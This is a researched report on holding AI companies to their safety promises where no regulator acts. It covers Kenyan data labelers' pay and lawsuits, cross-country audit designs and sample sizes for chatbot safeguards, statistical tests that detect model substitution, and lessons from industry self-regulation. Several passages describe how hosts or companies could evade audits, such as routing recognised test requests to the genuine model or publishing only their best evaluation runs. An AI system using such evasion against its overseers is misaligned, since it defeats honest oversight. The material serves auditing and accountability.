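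*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, is the best-known account of this work. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide or torture in graphic detail. Sama's staff labelled the passages so that OpenAI could build a tool to detect such content, and OpenAI later added the tool to ChatGPT.

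*OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) reproduces much of a TIME article based on interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. All four said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm was, but the payslips are good evidence on pay.

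OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the workers took home, according to TIME reporting quoted in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. The difference also had to cover taxes, managers and offices, but its size suggests that better pay would have been affordable. Doubling the lowest wage would have cost another $1.32 an hour, about 11% of OpenAI's rate, plus tax.

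Sama disputed parts of the account, saying that workers could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and that it asked them to label 70 passages in a nine-hour shift, not up to 250. OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers had contributed to its detection tool, and said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Even if both replies are accurate, they do not establish who should have ensured acceptable conditions.

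Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended the company's wages by arguing that paying much more would "distort local labor markets", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*. Her argument has some force where one foreign employer could draw teachers and nurses away from their jobs. It is a weaker argument against paying a living wage, which is meant to cover only a basic standard of life.

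### Pay and job security since then

Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on working conditions, has assessed Sama twice. It awards up to ten points for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, each only where it has enough evidence. In the 2023 assessment, Sama first scored zero, then five after it announced 24 changes. It scored three in the follow-up.

The follow-up drew on company documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 workers, out of more than 3,000 in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. Sama did not let the researchers visit its offices or survey the whole workforce, so they recruited people through unions, other contacts and social media. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to come forward. Fairwork doesn't treat the interviews as a representative sample, and says that a company may miss a point simply for lack of evidence.

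In 2023 Fairwork gave credit for commitments, but in 2025 it counted only policies and practices already in place, so the fall from five to three doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments. One of the seven was to make one-year contracts the default, which Sama had not done, although it now matched contracts to the length of each project. The drop shows how much a score can depend on taking promises at face value, which is a risk for anyone judging AI companies by the promises they publish.

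Sama kept only the points for paying at least the legal minimum wage, providing safe working conditions and offering decent contracts. Workers had reported unpaid overtime for meetings, wellness sessions and correcting their own tasks. Sama then rewrote its policy to count all of these as paid time, and Fairwork accepted the change. The written policy has improved, but that doesn't show that managers will follow it.

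Sama lost the point for a living wage. Its calculation of a living wage left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants, so the result was lower than independent estimates. In August 2025 it raised its lowest Kenyan salary from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings a month, which is about $238, or about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week. The lowest-paid labelers on the OpenAI project had taken home $1.32 an hour, although the comparison is rough because the shilling has lost value against the dollar since then.

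Job security was also poor. Sama gave no permanent contracts, even to people who had worked there for several years. Between projects it "benched" workers, who waited without pay or benefits to hear whether they would get another contract. Several workers said they did not complain because they feared being benched. Sama promised not to consider workers' past grievances when deciding whether to renew their contracts, one of 22 changes it made or promised during the assessment.

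Those changes may not help many people for long. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported in November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. A contractor's promises end when it closes, but the same standards could have applied to the next supplier if OpenAI or Meta had written them into its own contracts.

WageIndicator's survey extended beyond Sama. The foundation ran it with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group with about 1,100 members, and published preliminary results in June 2026. The 57 people who completed the survey were about 27 years old on average, and most had a university degree.

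| Finding | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in the previous month, from the main employer or platform | 21,850 shillings | 26,107 shillings |
| Earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs | 94% | 72% |
| Earned enough to cover living and work costs, by WageIndicator's measure | None | About 2 in 10 |

Most respondents thus earned at least the legal minimum for comparable jobs, but few earned enough to live on. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. Women earned 16% less per month than men on average, but this figure isn't adjusted for hours worked, which may explain part of the gap. Many respondents also did unpaid work, such as training or looking for tasks. Women averaged 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

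The survey is weak evidence about Kenyan data workers as a whole. It had only 57 responses, so even if the sample had been random, the "six in ten" figure could be anywhere from roughly 47% to 73%. The respondents were volunteers, and they answered during mass layoffs, which WageIndicator acknowledges probably increased their worries. However, the survey's finding on living costs agrees with Fairwork's, which came from different workers and methods.

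These jobs still have value to the workers. Fairwork cites a youth unemployment rate of 11.9% in Kenya. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, told WageIndicator that technology companies "are providing us with work", but he wants them to find out what the workers earn. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the labelers' association is seeking better pay, mental health care and the removal of strict non-disclosure agreements, rather than an end to the work.

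### The Kenyan cases against Meta

Former moderators have tried to hold Meta responsible for how Sama treated them. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued both companies in 2022. He alleged that job advertisements had hidden the nature of the work, and that this amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

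In January 2023 Sama dismissed more than 180 moderators and said it would close its moderation centre. They sued in March, alleging that the companies were punishing them for organising and that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta argued that it did not employ the moderators and that a Kenyan labour court had no jurisdiction over a company based elsewhere, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination*.

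Judges have mostly rejected those arguments at the preliminary stage. In June 2023, one judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, which supports the workers' case. Settlement talks collapsed that October. In December, however, a judge found that Meta was not in contempt of court for failing to pay the dismissed moderators, because it had taken lawful steps throughout the case, according to JURIST's *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta* (2023).

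The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial in Kenya over the dismissals. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion and that both Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices. The ruling did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong.

The labour court was due to rule in both cases on February 12, 2026, but postponed the rulings without setting a new date, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026) reports. The rulings would not have been final judgments, since neither case had gone to trial. The moderators said they might ask Kenya's chief justice to speed up the process. By mid-November there was no report of a ruling.

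In April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended another contract. The layoffs covered roughly a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had recorded at Sama. Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The labour rights group Equidem, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accused Meta of leaving when it should have corrected harms. These were probably not moderators' jobs, because Sama had stopped moderating content in March 2023.

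Sama's liquidation makes the question of who employed the moderators much more important. A court can order a bankrupt contractor to pay compensation, but the workers may never receive it. If Meta is also responsible, they could collect from one of the richest companies in the world. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, has called for compensation and tighter regulation. The group argues that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing claims against the contractor while the company that benefited avoids liability. Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure, although losing the Meta contract probably contributed.

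Kenya's government has been ambivalent about enforcing the law here. It wants outsourcing firms to create jobs, and in 2025 parliament was considering a bill that could limit their liability for violating workers' rights, according to Fairwork. Thirty-five technology workers challenged the bill in court. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*, they say that President William Ruto promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that industry representatives threatened to withdraw investment if the bill failed. If they are right, weak enforcement in Kenya is partly due to pressure from companies.

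### Is it any better in the United States and Spain?

An AI regulator would not normally set wages, and Kenya already has labour laws and a specialised labour court. It is fairer to ask whether stronger labour enforcement protects data workers. If it does, data workers in rich countries should avoid most of these problems.

A report on American data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a US union, describes the US industry as "fissured and opaque", with companies subcontracting through long chains of suppliers and platforms. In SOMO's account of Appen, for example, US workers who trained the Google model that became Gemini earned $10 an hour until they organised and won a rise to $14.50. A year later, Google announced that it was ending Appen's contract, saying it wanted to work more efficiently and would move the work to new suppliers.

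In Spain, the contractor Telus cut more than 2,000 jobs in 2025 after Meta ended its contract for content moderation. A small union has sued both companies and called the layoffs retaliation, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of the laid-off workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin.

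| Case | What workers had done before | Jobs lost | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Sama, Kenya, 2023 | Organised and sued over conditions | More than 180 | Lawsuit, not yet at trial |
| Google and Appen, 2024 | Won a pay rise in the US | At least 100 Appen employees, plus an unknown number of freelancers | Google moved the work to other suppliers |
| Meta and Telus, Spain, 2025 | Sued over alleged pay discrimination | 2,062 | The main unions agreed a redundancy package; a smaller union sued |
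| Meta and Sama, Kenya, 2026 | Earlier lawsuits still undecided | 1,108 | Sama began to liquidate |

In all four cases a client left after workers had organised or sued. This doesn't prove retaliation, because contracts also end for ordinary commercial reasons, and these cases attracted attention partly because of the dispute. Many other vendors may have kept their contracts after their workers organised. But the pattern shows that a client can leave a contractor in Barcelona about as easily as one in Nairobi.

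After the job losses, Spanish unions negotiated a package for everyone affected, while Kenyan moderators were still waiting for their case to be heard. Pay was also far higher in the US than in Kenya, but so are wages in almost every other occupation, and a labour regulator in Nairobi could not close that gap. Better enforcement therefore seems to improve what workers get when a job ends, but not to make the job secure or the client responsible for them.

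None of these studies compares one contractor doing the same work for the same client in two countries with similar wages but different labour enforcement, which would be a stronger test.

### Do working conditions affect the safeguards?

There are good reasons to think that badly treated workers produce worse safeguards, but there is little direct evidence. The clearest link is Sama's work for OpenAI, which produced labels that helped build a filter protecting ChatGPT users around the world. Sama stopped the work in February 2022, eight months early, because of the distress it caused. A shortage of labels could plausibly have weakened or delayed the filter, but TIME did not report that this happened, and OpenAI may have found the labels elsewhere.

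Speed could matter as well. A worker who reads 250 passages in a nine-hour shift has about two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight at Sama's figure of 70. Deciding whether a story describes abuse of a child or of an adult may take careful reading, and a tired person will probably make more mistakes.

A labeler may be the first to notice that the instructions have no category for a local slur, or that a filter keeps missing a new kind of scam. Fairwork's interviewees said they could lose their next contract for raising concerns about pay or hours, and workers who fear this may also keep quiet about faulty instructions or filters. Non-disclosure agreements also make it harder for them to warn anyone outside the company. California's protection for safety staff who report dangers probably doesn't cover a contractor's employee in Nairobi.

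In a 2009 experiment on Amazon's platform for small online tasks, however, the researchers Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. The tasks were sorting pictures and solving word puzzles, which are very different from reading about torture for months. Developers can also catch many mistakes by giving the same passage to several people and comparing their answers. With enough checking, the filter might work almost as well even if poor conditions seriously harm the workers.

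An experiment could settle much of this. A contractor could have two groups label the same passages under different quotas, compare their labels with experts', and train a filter on each group's labels. Nobody seems to have published such a test for safety labels.

Losing experienced people is probably the most serious risk, especially in languages with few reviewers. Sama's Nairobi moderators came from several African countries. When the contract moved to Majorel in 2023, none of the former Sama moderators who applied there got an interview, according to their side of the case. A company can replace an English-speaking reviewer from dozens of countries, but it has far fewer places to find someone with years of experience judging posts in Amharic or Somali.

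## What can outsiders check from a distance?

People in a country without a regulator can check some promises themselves, but for others they depend on documents and insiders. Anyone in Nairobi with an account can see whether ChatGPT refuses a dangerous request there. Testing ChatGPT could not have revealed what OpenAI's contractor paid its labelers in Nairobi. The public found out because workers talked to a reporter and payslips reached the press.

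### Which promises leave traces outside the company?

| Promise or practice | What outsiders can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | The reply, in any country or language | Whether the model, a filter or a hidden instruction caused it |
| Filters on text and images | Whether a prohibited request gets through | The filter's rules and any list of countries |
| Age checks | When the app asks for proof, and what it accepts | How often the system misjudges a user's age |
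| Launches and terms | Dates, countries and changes in wording | Why managers chose that order |
| Safety evaluations before release | Whatever the company publishes | Unpublished results and untested languages |
| Incident response | Public cases, and answers to outsiders' own complaints | The full incident log and response times by country |
| Contractors' conditions | Job advertisements, court papers, workers' accounts | Contracts, prices and counselling records |

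Outsiders can test refusals, filters, age checks and launch terms from a distance, though age checks are difficult to test. OpenAI's age prediction relies partly on an account's history, so a new test account reveals little about how the system treats a real teenager. For evaluations, incidents and contractors, outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own documents.

### Changing the country and nothing else

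Suppose a group wants to know whether a chatbot is as safe in Accra as in Dublin, two cities where people speak English but the law differs. The group writes several hundred requests that the company's own rules prohibit. It adds similar but harmless ones, such as a question about how loan scams work, so that the chatbot can't score well by refusing everything. Testers in both cities then send the same requests, word for word. If they also sent Hausa versions from both cities, the group could separate the effect of language from that of location.

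The testers should live in the two cities and use local phones, phone numbers, payment cards and app stores. Lipphardt and colleagues used VPNs for their location audit, but a VPN changes only the internet address, and a company may use other information to locate users. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the gateway OpenRouter, assigned users to countries by billing location because address data are often imprecise or anonymised. A few requests sent from a Ghanaian account through a Dublin connection would show whether a difference depends on the account or the connection.

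Testers should also connect directly to the developer rather than through a gateway or cloud host. A gateway may hide the tester's city, as may have happened in most of Pal's tests, and cloud hosts do some routing themselves. According to *HACO* (2026), Google's Vertex AI has a "global" access point that spreads requests across regions without showing where it processed each one. Auditors can avoid this by choosing a named region.

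The route can also change how a model behaves. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), researchers repeated 70 prompts to Claude Haiku 4.5. The full output changed on 31 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and on only 2 through Amazon's. The model's verdict changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on none through Amazon's, a difference that could be due to chance. An audit that used one route in Accra and the other in Dublin could still mistake such a difference for an effect of location.

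Programming interfaces often let users choose a dated version of a model, and auditors should use the same version throughout the test. Apps rarely offer this choice, so testers using them in both cities should send each request within the same hour, in random order, and record the model name shown on the screen.

Native speakers should grade the replies without knowing which city they came from. AI judges are cheaper, but their mistakes may vary from place to place. Pal found that, across twelve models, the more often a model complied with harmful requests, the less an AI judge agreed with a human reviewer. If a chatbot failed on 15% of requests in both English and Hausa, but the judge caught 90% of the English failures and 60% of the Hausa ones, the reported rates would be 13.5% and 9%, and the chatbot would seem safer in Hausa.

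Finally, auditors should keep their questions secret and change them, so that a company can't prepare for them as Meta did for Japanese officials' searches. A question stops being secret once an auditor sends it, because the company then has a copy. Auditors could reuse a small fixed set to track changes over time and use new questions for the rest. If a chatbot improved on the fixed set but not on the new questions, the company might have prepared for the test.

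Local testers take some risks that a researcher with a VPN can avoid. The company may ban their accounts, and it could refer them to the police if they ask for bomb-making instructions. Auditors therefore need legal advice in each country and, ideally, a promise from the company not to punish good-faith testing. The promise shouldn't require testers to identify their accounts in advance, because the company could then treat those accounts differently.

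### Why test the app as well as the programming interface?

Most researchers test AI models through a programming interface instead of the website or app, because a script can send thousands of requests that way overnight. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the two give the same results. In October 2025, a researcher in California sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through each company's website and programming interface. The websites blocked the team's scripts, so the researcher pasted in each statement by hand.

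The paper's abstract reports that the websites moderated 18% of replies, compared with 9% for Gemini's interface and 13% for ChatGPT's, but these are the shares of pairs in which GPT-4o, the judge, rated one reply more restrictive than the other. Other judges gave very different figures, as the table shows. Each number is out of 100 pairs, and the remaining pairs were ties.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: interface stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: interface stricter |
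|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges rated the website stricter more often than the interface, but only Claude's counts are too lopsided to be easily explained by chance. Even for GPT-4o's 18 to 9 split on Gemini, there would be about a one in eight chance of a split at least that uneven if the website and interface were equally strict. Claude rated ChatGPT's website stricter in 78 pairs and the researchers did so in 3, so the size of the effect depends almost entirely on who is judging. The team gave its standing instruction as a system prompt on the interface but pasted it into the message on the website, which could account for some of the difference.

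Reply length, which can be measured without a judge, differed a lot between the website and the interface. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the interface, while Gemini's averaged 1,746 on the website and 2,333 through the interface. The study therefore gives good evidence that the two routes deliver different products, but weak evidence that either is safer.

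The difference also isn't stable enough to correct for. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's programming interface, three times each. With GPT-5.3, 76% of replies in ChatGPT and 54% through the interface asked the patient for more information. With GPT-5.4 the pattern reversed, with 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the interface.

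The medical substance varied much less. The clinical concepts in GPT-5.3's replies overlapped by an average of 0.615 between the two routes, compared with 0.653 between repeated replies from the same route, on a scale where 1 means identical. The interface may therefore be a reasonable substitute for some questions, but auditors would have to recheck this for each new version.

Pu and colleagues used fresh chats with no memory or connected records, but a real account's history may affect the answers. They cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lungs. A test on blank accounts would miss such a failure. Auditors could give accounts in Accra and Dublin the same invented history before asking the test questions.

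A practical compromise is to run the full set of requests through the interface and a smaller sample by hand in the app. If the results differ, the app's result matters more for ordinary users.

### Why isn't one round enough?

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tests the same models every two weeks. It prompts them to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and records which pages they refuse to repeat. Few people use a chatbot this way, but the method makes refusals easy to count because the right answer is known in advance.

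Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change, and GPT-5 showed no such rise. The test used at most ten pages per topic, so the rise may involve only about four pages. But a team that tested the model from Accra on the first date and from Dublin on the second would have found a 40-point gap between the cities even if location had no effect.

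Replies also vary when the same request is repeated. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several of the pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any of the regular rounds. At that rate, two attempts from the same place would give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

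An audit can measure this noise by sending some requests twice from Accra. If two attempts from Accra disagree as often as one from Accra and one from Dublin, there is no sign of a location effect. Repeating the audit regularly is the only way to catch a safeguard that changes in one country when a law takes effect, because auditors can't collect the earlier replies afterwards.

### How many requests does an audit need?

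Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of harmful requests in Dublin and 15% in Accra. The auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a gap if it doesn't. If each city gets its own random selection of requests, the number needed per city is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The middle term, 0.2175, measures how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so smaller gaps take many more requests to detect. Telling 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 requests per city.

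The auditors need far fewer requests if they send the same ones from both cities. Suppose 9% of the requests fail in both cities, 6% fail only in Accra and 1% fail only in Dublin. The failure rates are still 15% and 10%, but the middle term falls to 0.07 − 0.05², or 0.0675. The auditors now need about 220 requests, each sent once from each city.

Matching helps because some requests are much harder to refuse than others. If requests were selected separately for each city, Accra might get more of the hard ones and look worse by chance. Giving both cities the same requests removes that source of chance. Pal did not analyse his results this way, but recommends it as the next step.

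With 220 matched requests, the auditors should expect about 13 to fail only in Accra and 2 only in Dublin. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only these 15. If each were equally likely to fail in either city, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur only about 0.7% of the time, so this would be strong evidence of a real gap.

The saving depends on how consistent the chatbot is. If its replies vary a lot between attempts, more requests will fail in one city and pass in the other by chance.

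| Design for detecting 10% against 15% | Requests per city | Replies to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests in each city | About 680 | About 1,360 |
| Same requests; 6% fail only in Accra, 1% only in Dublin | About 220 | About 440 |
| Same requests, noisier chatbot; 12% fail only in Accra, 7% only in Dublin | About 590 | About 1,180 |
| Same requests, ten pairs of cities, with a stricter 0.5% level for each pair | About 370 | About 740 per pair |

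The last row uses a stricter level because an audit with ten comparisons at the 5% level has a good chance of at least one false alarm. These figures apply only if the requests are distinct, not rewordings or translations of one another.

At two minutes per request, one tester using an app could finish 220 requests in just over seven hours, while 680 would take nearly 23. But an audit of 220 requests can't rule out rare failures. Even if none of them failed only in Accra, the true share of requests that do could still be as high as about 1.4%, which would be a lot if the requests were about making weapons.

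### Do two access points serve the same model?

A company could also give one country a smaller or more compressed model without changing any written rule. Outsiders can use statistical tests to look for this, even when the replies are all different. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents the best-known test.

Their test collects several replies to each prompt from two sources and measures how alike the replies are, by counting the positions at which two of them have the same character. If both sources run the same model with the same settings, a reply from one should resemble replies from the other about as much as it resembles replies from its own source. The test statistic is:

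distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If replies match at 40% of positions both within and between the sources, the distance is zero, but it rises to 0.2 if the match between the sources is only 30%. To test whether a distance of 0.2 could be chance, the auditor can shuffle the labels A and B many times and recompute the distance each time, much as Pal did with his city labels.

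In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and hidden watermarks. It nearly always detected a swap for a different model, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 access points, run by nine companies, for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 for serving something measurably different from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts whose access points all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

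To check a host, an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the public has no copy of GPT or Claude. But a location audit doesn't need one, because the auditor can compare replies from Accra directly with those from Dublin. This would show whether users in the two cities get the same model, though not whether it is the model the company tested before release.

Hosts could try to cheat by recognising a test's requests and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids conspicuous patterns of requests. The auditor sends natural-looking prompts, needs only one reply to each, and ranks that reply among others generated from a genuine copy of the model. If the host is running the same model, its reply should be equally likely to land at any rank. The test works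 only for models whose weights are public.

Tests can also wrongly flag honest hosts, because hosts choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted both earlier tests to prevent this. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model.

Mei and colleagues' own method scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the genuine model. It then corrects for anything that shifts all the replies together, such as a randomness setting, and counts the replies that still look out of place. Its false alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 honest access points. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings. The substitute closest to the genuine model was its previous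 release, and the method almost never detected one version of it when the replies were long. The method also works only if the genuine model's weights are public.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the most promising method for detecting changes to closed models. With randomness set as low as possible, a model nearly always begins its reply to a given prompt with the same word or word fragment. For a few prompts, two openings are almost equally likely, and the model varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model can make it settle on one. The auditor finds such prompts by trial and error, records the openings, and repeats the prompts later to see whether the openings have changed. Chauvin and colleagues report that their method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones, and they ran it on 131 access points.

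The method was designed to detect changes over time, but auditors could use the same prompts to compare servers in two cities. A broken tie would not necessarily mean the servers run different models, because a different chip or software version can also break a tie. Auditors would first need to measure how often ties break between two servers in the same country.

None of these methods measures safety directly. Two sources can differ because of a harmless software setting, or match perfectly on Wikipedia text while one has a weaker filter for dangerous requests. Auditors can partly address this by including harmful requests among the prompts, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did in its tests of unofficial resellers of well-known models. The paper warns that a pass covers only the prompts tested and doesn't certify that a seller is honest.

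### What could open the hidden part?

Signed records would let outsiders check that a company had not altered an evaluation afterwards. When a test ends, the company runs the report, the raw replies and the model's weights through a program that turns each into a short code, called a hash. It signs the codes with its digital key and posts them in a public log. If it later gives the report to a ministry in Accra, officials can recompute the report's code and compare it with the logged one without any legal power over the company, and even one changed digit would produce a mismatch.

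Signing evaluation records and entering them in a log that the company can't quietly change costs almost nothing in computing. The greater drawback for the company is that the records may become evidence against it in court. The main weakness of this method is that a signature shows who vouched for a record, but not whether the record is true or complete. A company could run an evaluation five times and sign only the best result. If it announced each evaluation in the log beforehand, outsiders could see which results were missing, though the company could still choose easy questions.

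A signed record also can't show that users are getting the model the company tested, which was the doubt raised about Google's Deep Think mode. Some secure chips can certify which software and weights they have loaded, but the company has to install the chips and outsiders have to trust their maker. A mathematical proof for every reply would require less trust but far more computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

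Confidential access would let auditors see records that a company has good reasons not to publish, such as security details or users' conversations. It could also settle some questions much faster than outside testing. For example, X never published the list of countries where it restricted Grok's images. Outsiders would need testers in dozens of countries to reconstruct that list, but an auditor with access to the settings might only need to look it up.

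Giving auditors access to company records requires skilled auditors, security vetting and a lot of company staff time, and every additional person who sees sensitive records could leak them. The company may also choose the auditor and decide what to show, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The public sees only a summary. As a safeguard, testers in several countries could file genuine complaints before an audit about faults they had found. The auditor could then check whether each complaint was in the incident log and how long the company took to answer.

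Pu and colleagues propose more limited access, in which regulators would require developers of consumer health AI to let researchers test the consumer product by script. Developers would have to build and maintain the connection. They would also know which requests came from researchers and could handle them differently, so researchers should compare some of the replies with ones they collected by hand from ordinary accounts.

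Protected reports from staff and contractors can reveal what a company left out of the file it gave the auditor or never wrote down. Such reporting requires a secure way to make contact, lawyers, people who can check the claims, and perhaps money for workers who lose their jobs. In many countries it would also require a change in the law or in the contracts that forbid workers to speak.

Such reports are incomplete because one person rarely sees the whole system, and silence may only mean that people are afraid. Documents help, as the payslips did in Nairobi, and so do claims that outsiders can test. If a labeler reports that a filter has no category for a common Amharic slur, an Amharic speaker with an ordinary account can check the same day whether the chatbot will use it.

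## Who could hold companies to their promises without a local regulator?

An Amharic speaker who shows that a chatbot's filter misses a slur can publish her result, but she can't make the company fix it. In a country without an active regulator, pressure on the company has to come from others, such as a foreign authority, a judge, a large customer or the other party to a binding contract. Chemical companies and clothing brands made voluntary promises long before AI developers did, and researchers have measured how well those promises worked.

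### A voluntary code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. The association required no outside checks and had not expelled anyone for falling short. One board member said the approach relied on gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

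Frontier safety frameworks are similar in that each developer chooses its own thresholds and usually decides for itself whether it has stayed within them.

Responsible Care was unusually easy to evaluate because US law makes factories report their toxic emissions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used these reports for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting 246 chemicals by toxicity and comparing each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

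The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved no faster than non-members. Some comparisons suggest that they improved more slowly, but that result disappears when each company is compared only with itself. That test is weak, because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The evidence that the programme didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

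Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have thought the programme had worked. Someone judging an AI pledge could easily make the same mistake. If a developer's models refuse dangerous requests more often after it signs, the improvement can be credited to the pledge only if developers that didn't sign improved less.

King and Lenox suspect that membership helped poor performers hide, because outsiders couldn't easily tell good members from bad ones. They contrast this with the US nuclear industry, whose association assessed its members. It twice sent an assessment to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox conclude that voluntary codes may need "informed outsiders" who can find out what a company is doing and penalise it.

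The chemical industry later moved somewhat in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with helping to improve the programme. But he and Lenox could do that research only because the law required companies to publish comparable data, and no such register exists for AI.

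### Do companies behave better when someone is watching?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings can be compatible, since a company that commits under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, while continued inspections give any company a reason to keep its word.

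Facilities with poor compliance records were much less likely to keep their commitments. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary promises will do the least good at the companies whose conduct is most worrying.

The inspectors in this study could visit the facilities that had made the commitments. But a user in Ghana depends on somebody watching from another continent, so her position is more like that of a worker in a factory that supplies a foreign brand. In *Codes in Context*, Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2014) analysed 44,383 audits of such factories in 47 countries from 2004 to 2009. Auditors checked compliance with the brands' codes of conduct on issues such as child labour, working hours and safety, and found an average of 6.4 violations per audit.

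Of the national conditions tested, press freedom had the strongest link with compliance. In a country one standard deviation higher on an index of press freedom, audits found 1.7 fewer violations, a drop of 27% from the average. For protective labour law, the difference was only 0.4 violations. The number of international advocacy groups in a country had no clear effect.

A free press could plausibly matter this much, because a factory owner who fears a newspaper story has a reason to fix problems even if no inspector comes. But the audits took place mainly in China and other Asian countries, so the result may partly reflect other differences between China and countries with freer media. National conditions also explain little of the variation in violations, since less than 8% of it was between countries and the rest was between audits within the same country.

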